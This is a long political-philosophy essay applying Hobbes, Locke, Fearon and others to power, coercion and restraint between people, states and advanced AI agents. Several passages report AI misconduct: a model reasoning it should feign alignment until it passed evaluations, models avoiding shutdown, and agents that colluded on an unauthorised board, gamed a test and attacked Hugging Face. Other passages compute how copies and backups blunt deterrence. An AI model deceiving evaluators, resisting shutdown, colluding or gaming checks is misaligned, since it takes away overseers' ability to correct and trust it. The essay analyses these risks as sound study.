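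Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory defines coercion partly in moral terms. A proposal coerces someone only if the proposal is wrongful and the person is entitled to give in to it. For example, someone may damage a car to save his arm, but he may not kill someone to save his flowers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed several baselines and let the choice depend on what was at issue.

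Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objected to moral baselines. People argue about whether a worker who must take a job or starve is choosing freely, because they think the answer bears on whether the economy is just. If we must first decide whether the employer is acting within his rights, we have already settled most of the question about justice. Kiener reports that Zimmerman thought an offer could also coerce if the person making it was preventing the other from being better off. An example would be an employer who offers a man a badly paid job while stopping him from finding other work.

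Zimmerman's objection also applies to the dispute between Hobbes and Locke. They disagree about whether a conquered people's promise is binding, largely because they disagree about what rights those people had before the conquest.

### An income in return for submission

Suppose one man controls a country's automated army and almost all its economy. People there used to earn $30,000 a year and elect their government. Now there are no elections, and people can earn nothing because machines do their jobs. He offers everyone $40,000 a year and protection from crime and invasion. In return, they must promise that neither they nor their descendants will ever strike, demand elections or try to replace him. He will not attack those who refuse, but they will get no income or protection. Nearly everyone accepts.

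Hobbes would say that they have to obey, because they got food and safety in exchange for their consent, even though they gave it out of fear. They would keep only their right to defend themselves, which he thinks nobody can give up. Their children would have to obey too, because Hobbes holds that a child owes obedience to whoever keeps it alive, and the controller would be paying for all the food. If the controller cut the income to $10,000, they could not call it an injustice.

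Locke would ask how the controller came to power. If he seized the country with his army, he is like the robber with the dagger, and people may take his money without owing him obedience. If he built the machines honestly and produced everything more cheaply, he has not robbed anyone. But Locke says in section 42 of the *First Treatise of Government* that using a man's desperate need to make him a vassal is no more just than enslaving him at dagger point. So Locke would probably reject this bargain too, and would certainly reject the promise on behalf of descendants.

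Locke would also doubt that the $40,000 belonged to the people who received it. He ridiculed the idea of granting someone land for ever while keeping the right to take it back tomorrow. He adds in chapter 3 of the *Second Treatise* that we must suppose anyone who would take away our freedom means to take everything else as well.

Rousseau asked what a people could gain by selling itself to a king, since kings live on what their subjects produce. The controller could answer that he feeds his subjects, but this would not satisfy Rousseau, who remarked that people live peacefully in dungeons too. Rousseau thought that giving up one's liberty meant giving up one's humanity, and that an agreement to do so was void.

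Hume would care least about the promises. If the controller kept order and fed everyone, his government would be more useful than many that Hume thought people should obey, and his subjects' grandchildren would probably consider it lawful.

Whether the proposal is a threat depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | What people have in it | How refusing compares | The proposal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can expect now | Nothing | No worse | An offer |
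| What they had before the machines | $30,000 and a vote | Much worse | A threat |
| What he owes them, if he may do as he likes with the machines | Nothing | No worse | An offer |
| What he owes them, if they have a right to a share and a say | An income and a vote | Much worse | A threat |

Two people who agree on every fact will therefore disagree about whether the controller is threatening anyone if one thinks he owns the machines outright and the other thinks everyone has a right to a share. The facts matter more under Zimmerman's test. The controller's offer looks coercive if he has fenced off land that refusers could have farmed, because he is then preventing them from being better off, but much less so if he has left them enough land to live on.

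It might also matter whether people can leave. Suppose a neighbouring country accepts 1,000 emigrants a year from a population of ten million, and fewer than 1,000 apply. Any one person can then refuse and leave, but the whole population cannot. An encyclopedia entry that shares Zimmerman's title, *Coercive Wage Offers*, reports a similar argument by the philosopher G. A. Cohen that workers may each be free to escape their class but collectively unfree to do so.

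### If he does not need their obedience

If the machines can run the country whatever the population does, the controller gains nothing from anyone's promise and could pay the same income without it.

In chapter 14, Hobbes distinguishes a contract from a free gift, which someone might make to seem generous or to relieve his own pity. If obedience is worth nothing to the controller, the income he pays his subjects looks like a gift. Hobbes says that a bare promise of a future gift does not oblige the giver, so the controller could stop paying whenever he liked. He might still enjoy being obeyed, as Hobbes's lovers of glory do, and so get something in return, but then his subjects' food would depend on his continuing to enjoy it.

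The machines also make it harder to tell whether Hobbes would count these people as subjects or captives. In his account, laws hold people because breaking them is dangerous, while chains physically stop them. Machines that punished people after they disobeyed would work like laws, but if they stopped every forbidden act beforehand, they would be more like a prison, however much room people had to move around. Hobbes says that prisoners owe their captor nothing, so by his reasoning people might owe the controller less as the controller's power over them became more complete.

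Hume's reason for obedience would weaken too, because the machines would keep order even if people disobeyed. People would still have reason to follow rules that protected them from one another, but it is less clear why they should not criticise the controller or try to replace him if neither could do any harm.

Hume and Rousseau both thought that rulers could not rule by force alone. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume argued that the governed are always stronger than their governors. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to win over his Mamluk soldiers. Rousseau wrote that the strongest man is never strong enough to remain master unless he turns his strength into right. He joked that Robinson Crusoe was safe from rebellion while alone on his island. A ruler with a loyal automated army could be about as safe from rebellion as Crusoe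 while living among millions of people.

Locke's verdict would stay the same, but his remedies would be of little use. He tells conquered people to keep appealing to heaven, by which he means taking up arms, until they recover their rights. He says a victim with no means of redress has "nothing left but patience". He would still hold the controller to his word, since he thinks promises bind even God and nobody forced the controller to make his. So the controller would have a duty to keep paying people even though their own promises did not bind them.

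Making the income conditional would also be harder to defend. A ruler who needs soldiers and taxes can say that he cannot protect people who refuse to contribute, but this controller could not. Kiener notes that some philosophers object to proposals that tie a legitimate act to an improper demand, as when a blackmailer threatens to report a real crime. Even if the controller had no duty to feed anyone, he would be making hungry people sign away their political rights for food he could just as easily give them without the signature.

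## Could people and copyable AI agents have reason for mutual restraint?

The controller's machines obey him, so his subjects have only him to bargain with. But an AI agent, meaning a system that works on a task over many steps with little human direction, might pursue something that nobody wanted. If it could also resist its owner, people would face a party that could hurt them and that they might be able to hurt in return. Hobbes thought people in this position should accept mutual restraint, but he relied on facts about human bodies that mostly don't apply to software.

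| | A person in Hobbes's state of nature | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Has one, which nobody can replace | Can run as many copies, and a backup can restore it |
| Rest | Has to sleep | Can run day and night |
| Allies | Has to find people he can trust | Can work with copies of itself |
| Needs | Can often find food alone | Needs chips and electricity, which people own |
| What enemies can do | Kill him, rob him or frighten him | Pause it, delete it, retrain it or cut off its hardware |

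### Copies, backups and chips

In the restraint inequality, *L* is the loss an agent would suffer from a reprisal. If the agent has *k* interchangeable copies and a reprisal destroys one, the loss is only about *L*/*k*. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10, a loss of 1,000 and no cooperation at stake, restraint was the better choice once the chance of reprisal passed 1 per cent. For an agent with 10 copies, the chance of losing one has to pass 10 per cent. With more than 100 copies, even the certain loss of one would not deter the agent.

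Dividing by *k* gives only a rough estimate. When one copy stops, the others may take over its work, so the loss may be smaller than *L*/*k*. If the last copy stops, the loss may be nearly all of *L*.

People can endanger much more than one copy of an agent by threatening to delete the model's weights. Backups reduce this danger. Suppose an agent's backups are in separate places, and people have a 90 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the rest. They would have a 59 per cent chance of deleting all the backups if there were five, which is more than enough to deter the agent, but only a 0.5 per cent chance if there were 50, which is too low to deter it.

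But backups still need data centres to run on, so people may find a large model much easier to stop than to erase.

A developer can retrain a model by adjusting its weights until it pursues something else, though not always what the developer intended. Hobbes did not have to consider this possibility, since a man frightened into obeying a conqueror still wants what he wanted before.

Similar copies may also share weaknesses. A trick that disables one copy will probably disable the rest. A developer can also put one copy through thousands of simulated temptations before trusting any of them, but this testing only works if the agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately gave a version of its Claude model an unwanted goal. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should pretend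 to be aligned until it had passed every evaluation.

### What counts as death?

When a person dies, their body, memories and plans all end together. For an AI agent, these can end separately. One run may end while other copies continue. A company may pause every copy but keep the weights, so it can restart them years later. It may also retrain the model, which then keeps running with a different aim.

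An agent's goal determines which of these it has reason to avoid. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only aim is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It would lose little if one copy stopped while a thousand others kept searching, but if its developer retrained it to write poetry, the search would end. An agent whose task ends at midnight would have no reason to care about a threat to delete it the next day.

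Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, and about whether consciousness is enough to make its treatment matter morally. Salib and Goldstein set these questions aside because their argument depends only on behaviour. A threat can change an agent's behaviour if the agent can foresee the punishment and the punishment would set back something it pursues. So a threat might deter a system that feels nothing, and might not work on one that suffers if it cannot plan.

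There is some evidence that current systems act to avoid shutdown or changes to their goals. In one set of experiments that Salib and Goldstein cite, models did so when it served objectives the researchers had given them. This suggests that the models avoided shutdown because it would have interfered with a task, so the experiments are weaker evidence that they had any lasting interest in survival.

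### Can AI agents combine?

Hobbes's weak people are dangerous largely because they can combine, and an incident in July 2026 shows that AI agents can too. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult hacking test and intended each to work alone. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

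METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated together and took no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy among the agents that exchanged tips. When the agent that created the board ran low on its computing budget, it passed its work to a successor with more resources, which then assigned jobs to the others.

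If each of 700 people in a conspiracy had a 2 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others, the chance of it staying secret would be less than one in a million. Agents that run on the same model probably don't behave independently, so this calculation may not apply to them. If one copy would not report the others, most of the rest may not either. AI agents might therefore form much larger confederacies than people can.

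The incident is much weaker evidence about the agents' aims. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to help each other cheat on the test. They found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. An agent pursuing a high score could do all this without fearing shutdown or being hostile to people.

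Even the handover to a successor fits this explanation, because it kept the work going when the first agent could not. Axios also reports that agents "sacrificed their own" while looking for ways to beat the test. If that is a fair description, they treated individual runs as expendable, which Hobbes's people would not do with their own lives. Attacking a company to pass a test is also very different from threatening people to win better treatment.

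### A model in which each side strikes first

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that people and future AIs could end up in a state of nature. Their model concerns AIs that have goals people do not share, can plan around what people will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning that they have some chance of escaping human control but would also risk something in a fight. Under current law, such an AI would be its owner's property and have no rights.

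Each side can attack or hold back. For people, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | AIs attack | AIs hold back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People hold back | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. By attacking, people get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs hold back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the AIs attack. The same is true of the AIs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

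The model treats people as one player, but Salib and Goldstein also explain why a single company might start the conflict. If a company's AI shares 40 per cent of its goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone may suffer if the AI resists.

Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A legal right not to be shut down sounds more promising. Suppose people go on exploiting the AIs but treat them well enough to leave them with 1,500, and keep 3,500 for themselves. The AIs would do better to obey than to fight for 1,000, and people would do better than if they left the AIs alone.

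But this peace depends on the exact numbers. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to divide with the AIs. People would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. If people did leave them alone, the AIs would gain by attacking. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since they give something up by keeping it, and the AIs could expect this.

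### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, which it could use as it liked. Courts could enforce that contract, but they could not enforce a promise by both sides never to attack each other, because a successful attacker could destroy the courts.

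In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is still worth 5,000, but it ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

This calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth less than 99.94 per cent of the one before, the total never reaches 5,000, however long trade continues. With one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20 per cent a year. An AI that thought its owner was more than 20 per cent likely to replace it each year might therefore still gain by attacking. Bigger or more frequent trades would make peace easier.

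Even when peace is worth more than attacking, each side has to trust the other. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000. A party that holds back gets 6,000 if the other does too, and nothing if the other attacks. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50 per cent. That threshold rises to 83 per cent if trade is worth 10,000, and falls to 9 per cent if trade is worth 5,100. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would show them that people intend to cooperate. Without enough trust, Hobbes's argument for anticipation still applies.

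They also point to evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they may not apply to copyable AI agents, because they come from people, who each have one life and cannot copy themselves.

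An earlier experiment relied on a sovereign instead of trade. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, argues that Hobbes's theory of human nature fits AI agents well. Long treats the state of nature as a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the others will, and to defect if they won't. The agents in his simulation learn from rewards by trial and error. They learned to cooperate once he let them take account of how their opponents were learning and set up, by majority vote, a sovereign that changed the rewards.

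The result shows that a sovereign can help learning agents out of a bad pattern, but Long's sovereign controls the rewards from which the agents learn what to do. Hobbes's sovereign lacks that power and has to threaten people whose aims he cannot alter. A developer has similar power over a model in training. It is much less clear who could act as sovereign between people and an AI that already resists its developer.

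### What if AIs need nothing from people?

The trading model fails if people have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept this but think people could remain useful even after AIs become better at every task. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Her half hour is worth $500, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because guiding a robot to do the job would use chips it needs for something else.

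An AI's reason for restraint depends heavily on what it is short of. People do not need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can compensate them with energy or food. But if it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses up the resource it needs most. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

The lawyer's example also doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Suppose AIs gain $2 a day from a person's work and would gain $50 a day by using the land that supports her. Trading with her would still be profitable, but taking the land would be more profitable, as many settlers in Tasmania concluded.

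The destruction a war would cause might protect people for longer than their work does. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would then prefer any settlement that gave each more than 40 per cent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could keep the losses from war high by preparing to destroy the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. People could manage without those chips, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware. But the AIs would have a reason to disable the means of destroying chip production before people could use it.

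### Would rights make AIs more dangerous?

An AI with property could buy more computing power, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to an AI that is too weak to threaten anyone, or to one so strong that it has nothing to fear. For AIs between these extremes, their model predicts war if the AIs have no rights, so they argue that granting rights would, at worst, delay it.

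They admit that a delay could be disastrous. People who might have won an early war could lose a later one to an AI that had used its wealth to become unbeatable. Suppose people would lose half of all early wars and every later one. If an early war is certain without rights, granting rights reduces the risk of defeat as long as the chance of a later war is below 50 per cent. If the chance of an early war is only 20 per cent, the chance of a later one must be below 10 per cent. Their case for rights is therefore much weaker if AIs and people could probably have avoided war anyway.

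Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep comprehensive secrets from people. Courts could fine an AI that broke these rules, though a fine would be pointless if the AI owned nothing. The limit on copying seems especially important, because an AI with more copies has less to lose from the destruction of any one. But an AI able to resist shutdown may also be able to copy itself illegally, and a fine will not deter it if the copies are worth more to it than the fine.

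### Which side is weaker?

For now AI systems are the weaker party. Owners can delete a model or put it to work without its agreement, so they have little to fear from its retaliation and little to gain from its goodwill. By Hobbes's argument, they therefore have almost no reason for restraint. If these systems turned out to have interests, they would be in much the same position as Hume's weak creatures.

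Salib and Goldstein, whose article appeared a month before the Hugging Face attack, classify current AIs as weak because people can reliably control them. The attack does not refute this, but the agents had been using their message board for days, which shows that an off switch is useful only if someone notices in time to use it.

If AIs become stronger, both sides may have reason for restraint for a while. But people could see that period coming, and a party that is strong now and expects to be weak later has a reason to attack while it can. The other side has a reason to hide its growing strength. Trade reduces the temptation to attack only if people expect the AIs to go on needing them.

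People might eventually be the weaker party even if an AI had not attacked anyone. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers an AI that is far more capable than any human institution and holds a limited public office, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. People could suspend it and would have to renew its mandate regularly. Even assuming that the AI tries to do its job, Rost finds serious problems on four of six tests of good government. Better institutions might solve two of them by limiting the AI's powers and ensuring that government could survive its failure. Rost thinks new political theory is needed for the other two, which are that citizens could not follow the AI's reasons and could not effectively contest its power.

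Rost argues that government depends on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor, judge the answers and replace him. They might be unable to follow a much more capable AI's reasoning, assess its answers or tell whether it had evaded their penalties. Normally, when one of these checks fails, the others can compensate, but here the gap in ability would cause them all to fail.

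People might not be able to understand a superhuman system's reasoning even if its developer published all of it. Rost discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit more crimes. Experts could have understood COMPAS, by contrast, if its developer had not kept the details secret.

Rost describes a gap in ability, which is different from a gap in vulnerability. A brilliant system with a working off switch is still vulnerable. But people have to know when to use the switch, and the system may be better at predicting them than they are at predicting it. Other AI systems could help people watch it, and Rost accepts that several systems with different goals might check one another. People would then have to judge whether the systems were doing so.

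The same gap could lead to conflict while AIs were still only trading with people. An AI might keep its contracts because it valued the trade, or because it was waiting until it could safely attack. If people could not tell which, they might think an attack was likely enough that they should strike first.

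## What could bind the strong when no one can threaten them?

An AI that kept its contracts only until it could safely attack would be exploiting what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a promise but at least one of them cannot make it believable. If two parties who can hurt each other agree on equal terms and one later becomes much stronger, the stronger one has a reason to break its word, because it could take more than the agreement gives it. The other party could have foreseen this when they made the agreement.

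In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that someone who keeps his side of a bargain first, with no common power to make the other party keep his, "does but betray himself to his enemy". Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish either party. But if one party becomes stronger than everyone else together, nobody can punish it.

### Why the side that is falling behind may strike first

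In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon uses commitment problems to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off. He imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings do not help, as Hoekstra suspected of the state of nature, because the one who is shot dead cannot retaliate.

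Fearon also states when peace between two such states becomes impossible. Let *p*₁ be the first state's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *p*₂ its chance if the other does. War costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂, as shares of whatever they are fighting over. No peaceful division can hold if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*₁ + *c*₂

Suppose that war costs each side 10 per cent of what is in dispute, and that whoever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning it all. Each side then needs at least 60 per cent to make peace worthwhile, so no division can satisfy both.

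A shift in power can cause war even if striking first brings no such advantage. Suppose countries A and B share 100 units of wealth, of which 10 arrive this year and 90 next year or later. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the wealth not yet divided. This year the odds are even, so each country expects 40 from fighting. Next year B will have AI weapons and a 95 per cent chance of winning. It could expect 75.5 from a war over the remaining 90, so it would have no reason to leave A more than 14.5. Even if B gave A all of this year's 10, A would end up with at most 24.5, which is less than the 40 it expects from attacking now. A therefore does better to attack, although an even split would have given each country 50.

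If B's chance of winning were to rise only to 55 per cent, A could get as much as 60.5 by waiting, and the two might stay at peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, likewise finds that the shift has to be large and rapid to cause war. The temporarily stronger side uses its power while it can because it knows the other will want to break any deal later.

Fearon's account is a version of Hobbes's anticipation in which the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly, whereas Hobbes's frightened man may attack a neighbour whose intentions he has misjudged. B may prefer a peaceful deal to war, and A may know it, but both can see that B will have a reason to break the deal once it is strong enough to take more. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops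 it is significant.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this explanation leaves out how fighting solves the problem. The same question applies to an attack on an AI project. If bombing a data centre delayed the project by only a year, the attacker would face the same choice a year later, with an angrier opponent.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A party should be more willing to make a promise before it knows that it will be the strong one. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers such a deal between the United States and China. In its example, each country now controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, but they could agree in advance to have 5,000 each.

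Forethought assumes that every tenfold increase is equally valuable, so that going from 1 to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. An even chance of 1 or 10,000 is then only as good as a guaranteed 100, and the deal offers 5,000. The preference for the deal depends on this assumption, because a government that valued every unit equally would slightly prefer to gamble, since the average outcome is 5,000.5.

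The deal also becomes less attractive to the leader as the odds diverge. A power with a 90 per cent chance of winning should still accept an even split, because its gamble is worth about 3,980 units. With a 95 per cent chance, the gamble is worth about 6,310 units, so it should refuse. Less equal splits remain possible, but the total gain from making a deal shrinks.

The best argument for agreeing early is that even selfish parties have a reason to accept fair terms while they don't know who will win. Rawls had to imagine people who did not know their place in society, but here the ignorance is real. Governments may not feel ignorant, though. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, and added that there would probably be no second place. This is close to Forethought's premise, but a president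 who also expects to win has little reason to share.

Enforcement is the weakest point, as Forethought recognises. Once the winner knows that it has won, it can break the deal and ignore any sanctions. Forethought discusses several remedies:

- The two powers could grow in step and punish each other's small violations. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single violation is decisive. One side might build the decisive technology in secret.
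- They could agree on terms for 20 years and then renegotiate. But the stronger side would demand better terms, so both would have a reason to race as the deadline approached.
- Each could give AI systems the power to retaliate, or even to damage its own side if it broke the deal. It would be hard for the other side to check that those systems would really do so.
- They could jointly build a force, controlled by AI, that was strong enough to punish either of them. Whoever captured it would win everything, though Forethought hopes that its designers could make it tamper-proof.

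The last of these is a Hobbesian sovereign made of software. Nobody could threaten it either, so the outcome would depend entirely on how well its makers had designed it. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but says it is fairly unsure.

Even a deal that held would protect only the parties to it. The United States and China could share the future equally and leave their own citizens with nothing. Citizens could try to bargain early, while governments still need their work and votes, but they might accept too little. Forethought notes that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums.

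### Keeping rivals equal

The economist Kaushik Basu would rather stop anyone from getting that far ahead. In a September 2026 column for the Indian newspaper Mint, he notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly, and that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and others also had the bomb. He suggests the same may be true of AI, so the United States should not push ahead even if China refuses to sign an agreement.

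The history supports him only in part. The United States kept its nuclear monopoly until 1949 and dropped no more atomic bombs in the last four years of it. The approach of equality was also dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government later considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both were responses to a rival that was about to catch up.

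Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AI powers equal through the threat of sabotage. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals might begin with spying and secret sabotage, such as tampering with training data, then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, and think it already describes relations between the leading powers, because AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still get in.

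This proposal requires less trust than most, since a saboteur does not have to take a rival's word. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would keep working too.

But they accept that the arrangement needs upkeep. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other. Similarly, states could agree not to fortify their data centres, and could let inspectors check that a project was harmless. The precedent also shows that a state can abandon its promise to remain vulnerable. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

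*Against racing to AGI (2025)* raises a different objection. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. A state would have to choose between letting its rival win and bombing what might be a nuclear power.

Sabotage could also create the imbalance it was supposed to prevent, because a state that disabled its rival's project and continued its own would gain a lead. The rival would then have a reason to attack first, as in Fearon's condition.

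Threats between states would also do little to protect people from their own rulers. Foreign governments might risk a war to stop a dictator from dominating the world, but probably not to stop him from automating his police. Basu's other proposal, a special tax on the fortunes of the very rich, targets domestic power. He fears that oligarchs who command swarms of AI agents could become stronger than most governments. The tax might prevent this, but only if a government imposes it while it can still make the oligarchs pay.

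### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A ruler with an automated army does not have to worry that it will refuse to fire, unless someone has built it to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing AI agents to obey human laws, even when their owners tell them not to. Agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says it is essential to verify that agents obey the law before giving them any government power.

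This idea is attractive because it does not require the victims to be strong. If a president ordered law-following robots to arrest the legislature, they would refuse. He could not bribe them, and they would have no families for him to threaten.

Robots that run copies of the same model would either all refuse an illegal order or all obey it. Suppose a plotter has 1,000 soldiers, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. About 100 will obey him. If he has 1,000 robots that run one model, and the model has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 90 per cent chance that none will obey him and a 10 per cent chance that all of them will. A country could reduce that risk by buying models from several makers, as long as the models did not share the same flaw.

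The model might also only appear to follow the law. Developers have already seen a model reason about passing its evaluations while hiding an unwanted goal. And a ruler who controls the weights could have engineers retrain his robots to obey him. So someone else would have to control changes to the model, and be able to keep that control when the ruler objected.

Even an AI that always obeyed the law would protect people only as well as the law did. Hobbes says in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* that a sovereign is not subject to civil law, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. In 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, and an army that followed the law might have enforced them. Law-following AI is therefore a better defence against a coup than against a tyrant who has taken over the legislature. Designers could make the AI obey a constitution as well, but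 someone would still have to decide what the constitution meant.

### Promises without enforcement

The remaining hope is that powerful people will restrain themselves out of conscience, concern for their reputation or respect for the law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Zachary Basu of Axios reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump also compared it to a constitution, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

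The accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The article calls the outside audit the most interesting feature, because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. But the accord does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

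CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January 2027. CNA mentions no penalty for missing either date.

The companies have some reason to comply anyway. The accord says its steps may one day become law, so a company that ignored them might bring on stricter rules. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is investigating several AI companies. A White House task force is also considering how to apply existing liability laws to them. So if the companies keep their promises, we will learn little about how they would behave if nobody could hurt them.

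The accord is also aimed at a different danger, that of models failing to work as intended. Its controls are supposed to prevent such failures, but a model that helped its owner seize power might be doing exactly what he intended.

Reputation restrains people more when they need allies. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever breaking it benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive alone in the state of nature, and that no group will knowingly take in a man who cheats his partners. This gives a company that needs customers and staff a good reason to keep its promises, but the argument fails for someone whose machines have replaced his allies. Courts have a similar weakness, since a judge's ruling stops a president only if armed people, or armed machines, will enforce it.

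Conscience could still restrain such a person, and it is the only one of these motives that does not depend on what others can do to him. But his subjects could not verify it beforehand, and his successor might not share it.

### Preserving vulnerability or replacing it

Some of these answers preserve equal vulnerability by design, and others put something else in its place.

| Answer | Effect on equal vulnerability | Who benefits most |
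|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth under an early deal | Preserves it | The powers that made the deal |
| Threatened sabotage | Preserves it | States able to carry out the threat |
| A tax on great fortunes | Preserves some of it | Governments and citizens, against private owners |
| A jointly built enforcer | Replaces it with a stronger power | The powers that built the enforcer |
| Law-following AI | Replaces it with refusal by machines | Anyone the law protects |
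| Conscience, reputation and law | Replace it with character, outside opinion and willing enforcers | Anyone the strong party or its enforcers care about |

Equal vulnerability is easiest to preserve between great powers, which already have the means to hurt each other. Citizens have to rely more on the replacements, but a country could also deliberately preserve some of its citizens' power. For example, it could limit how much of its police force it automates, so that a ruler would still need human officers, who might refuse orders. Limiting automation in the army would be harder, because a foreign enemy might not limit its own. A government could later repeal the limit on police, as the United States abandoned the missile treaty, but it would have to do so in public, while most of the police were still human.
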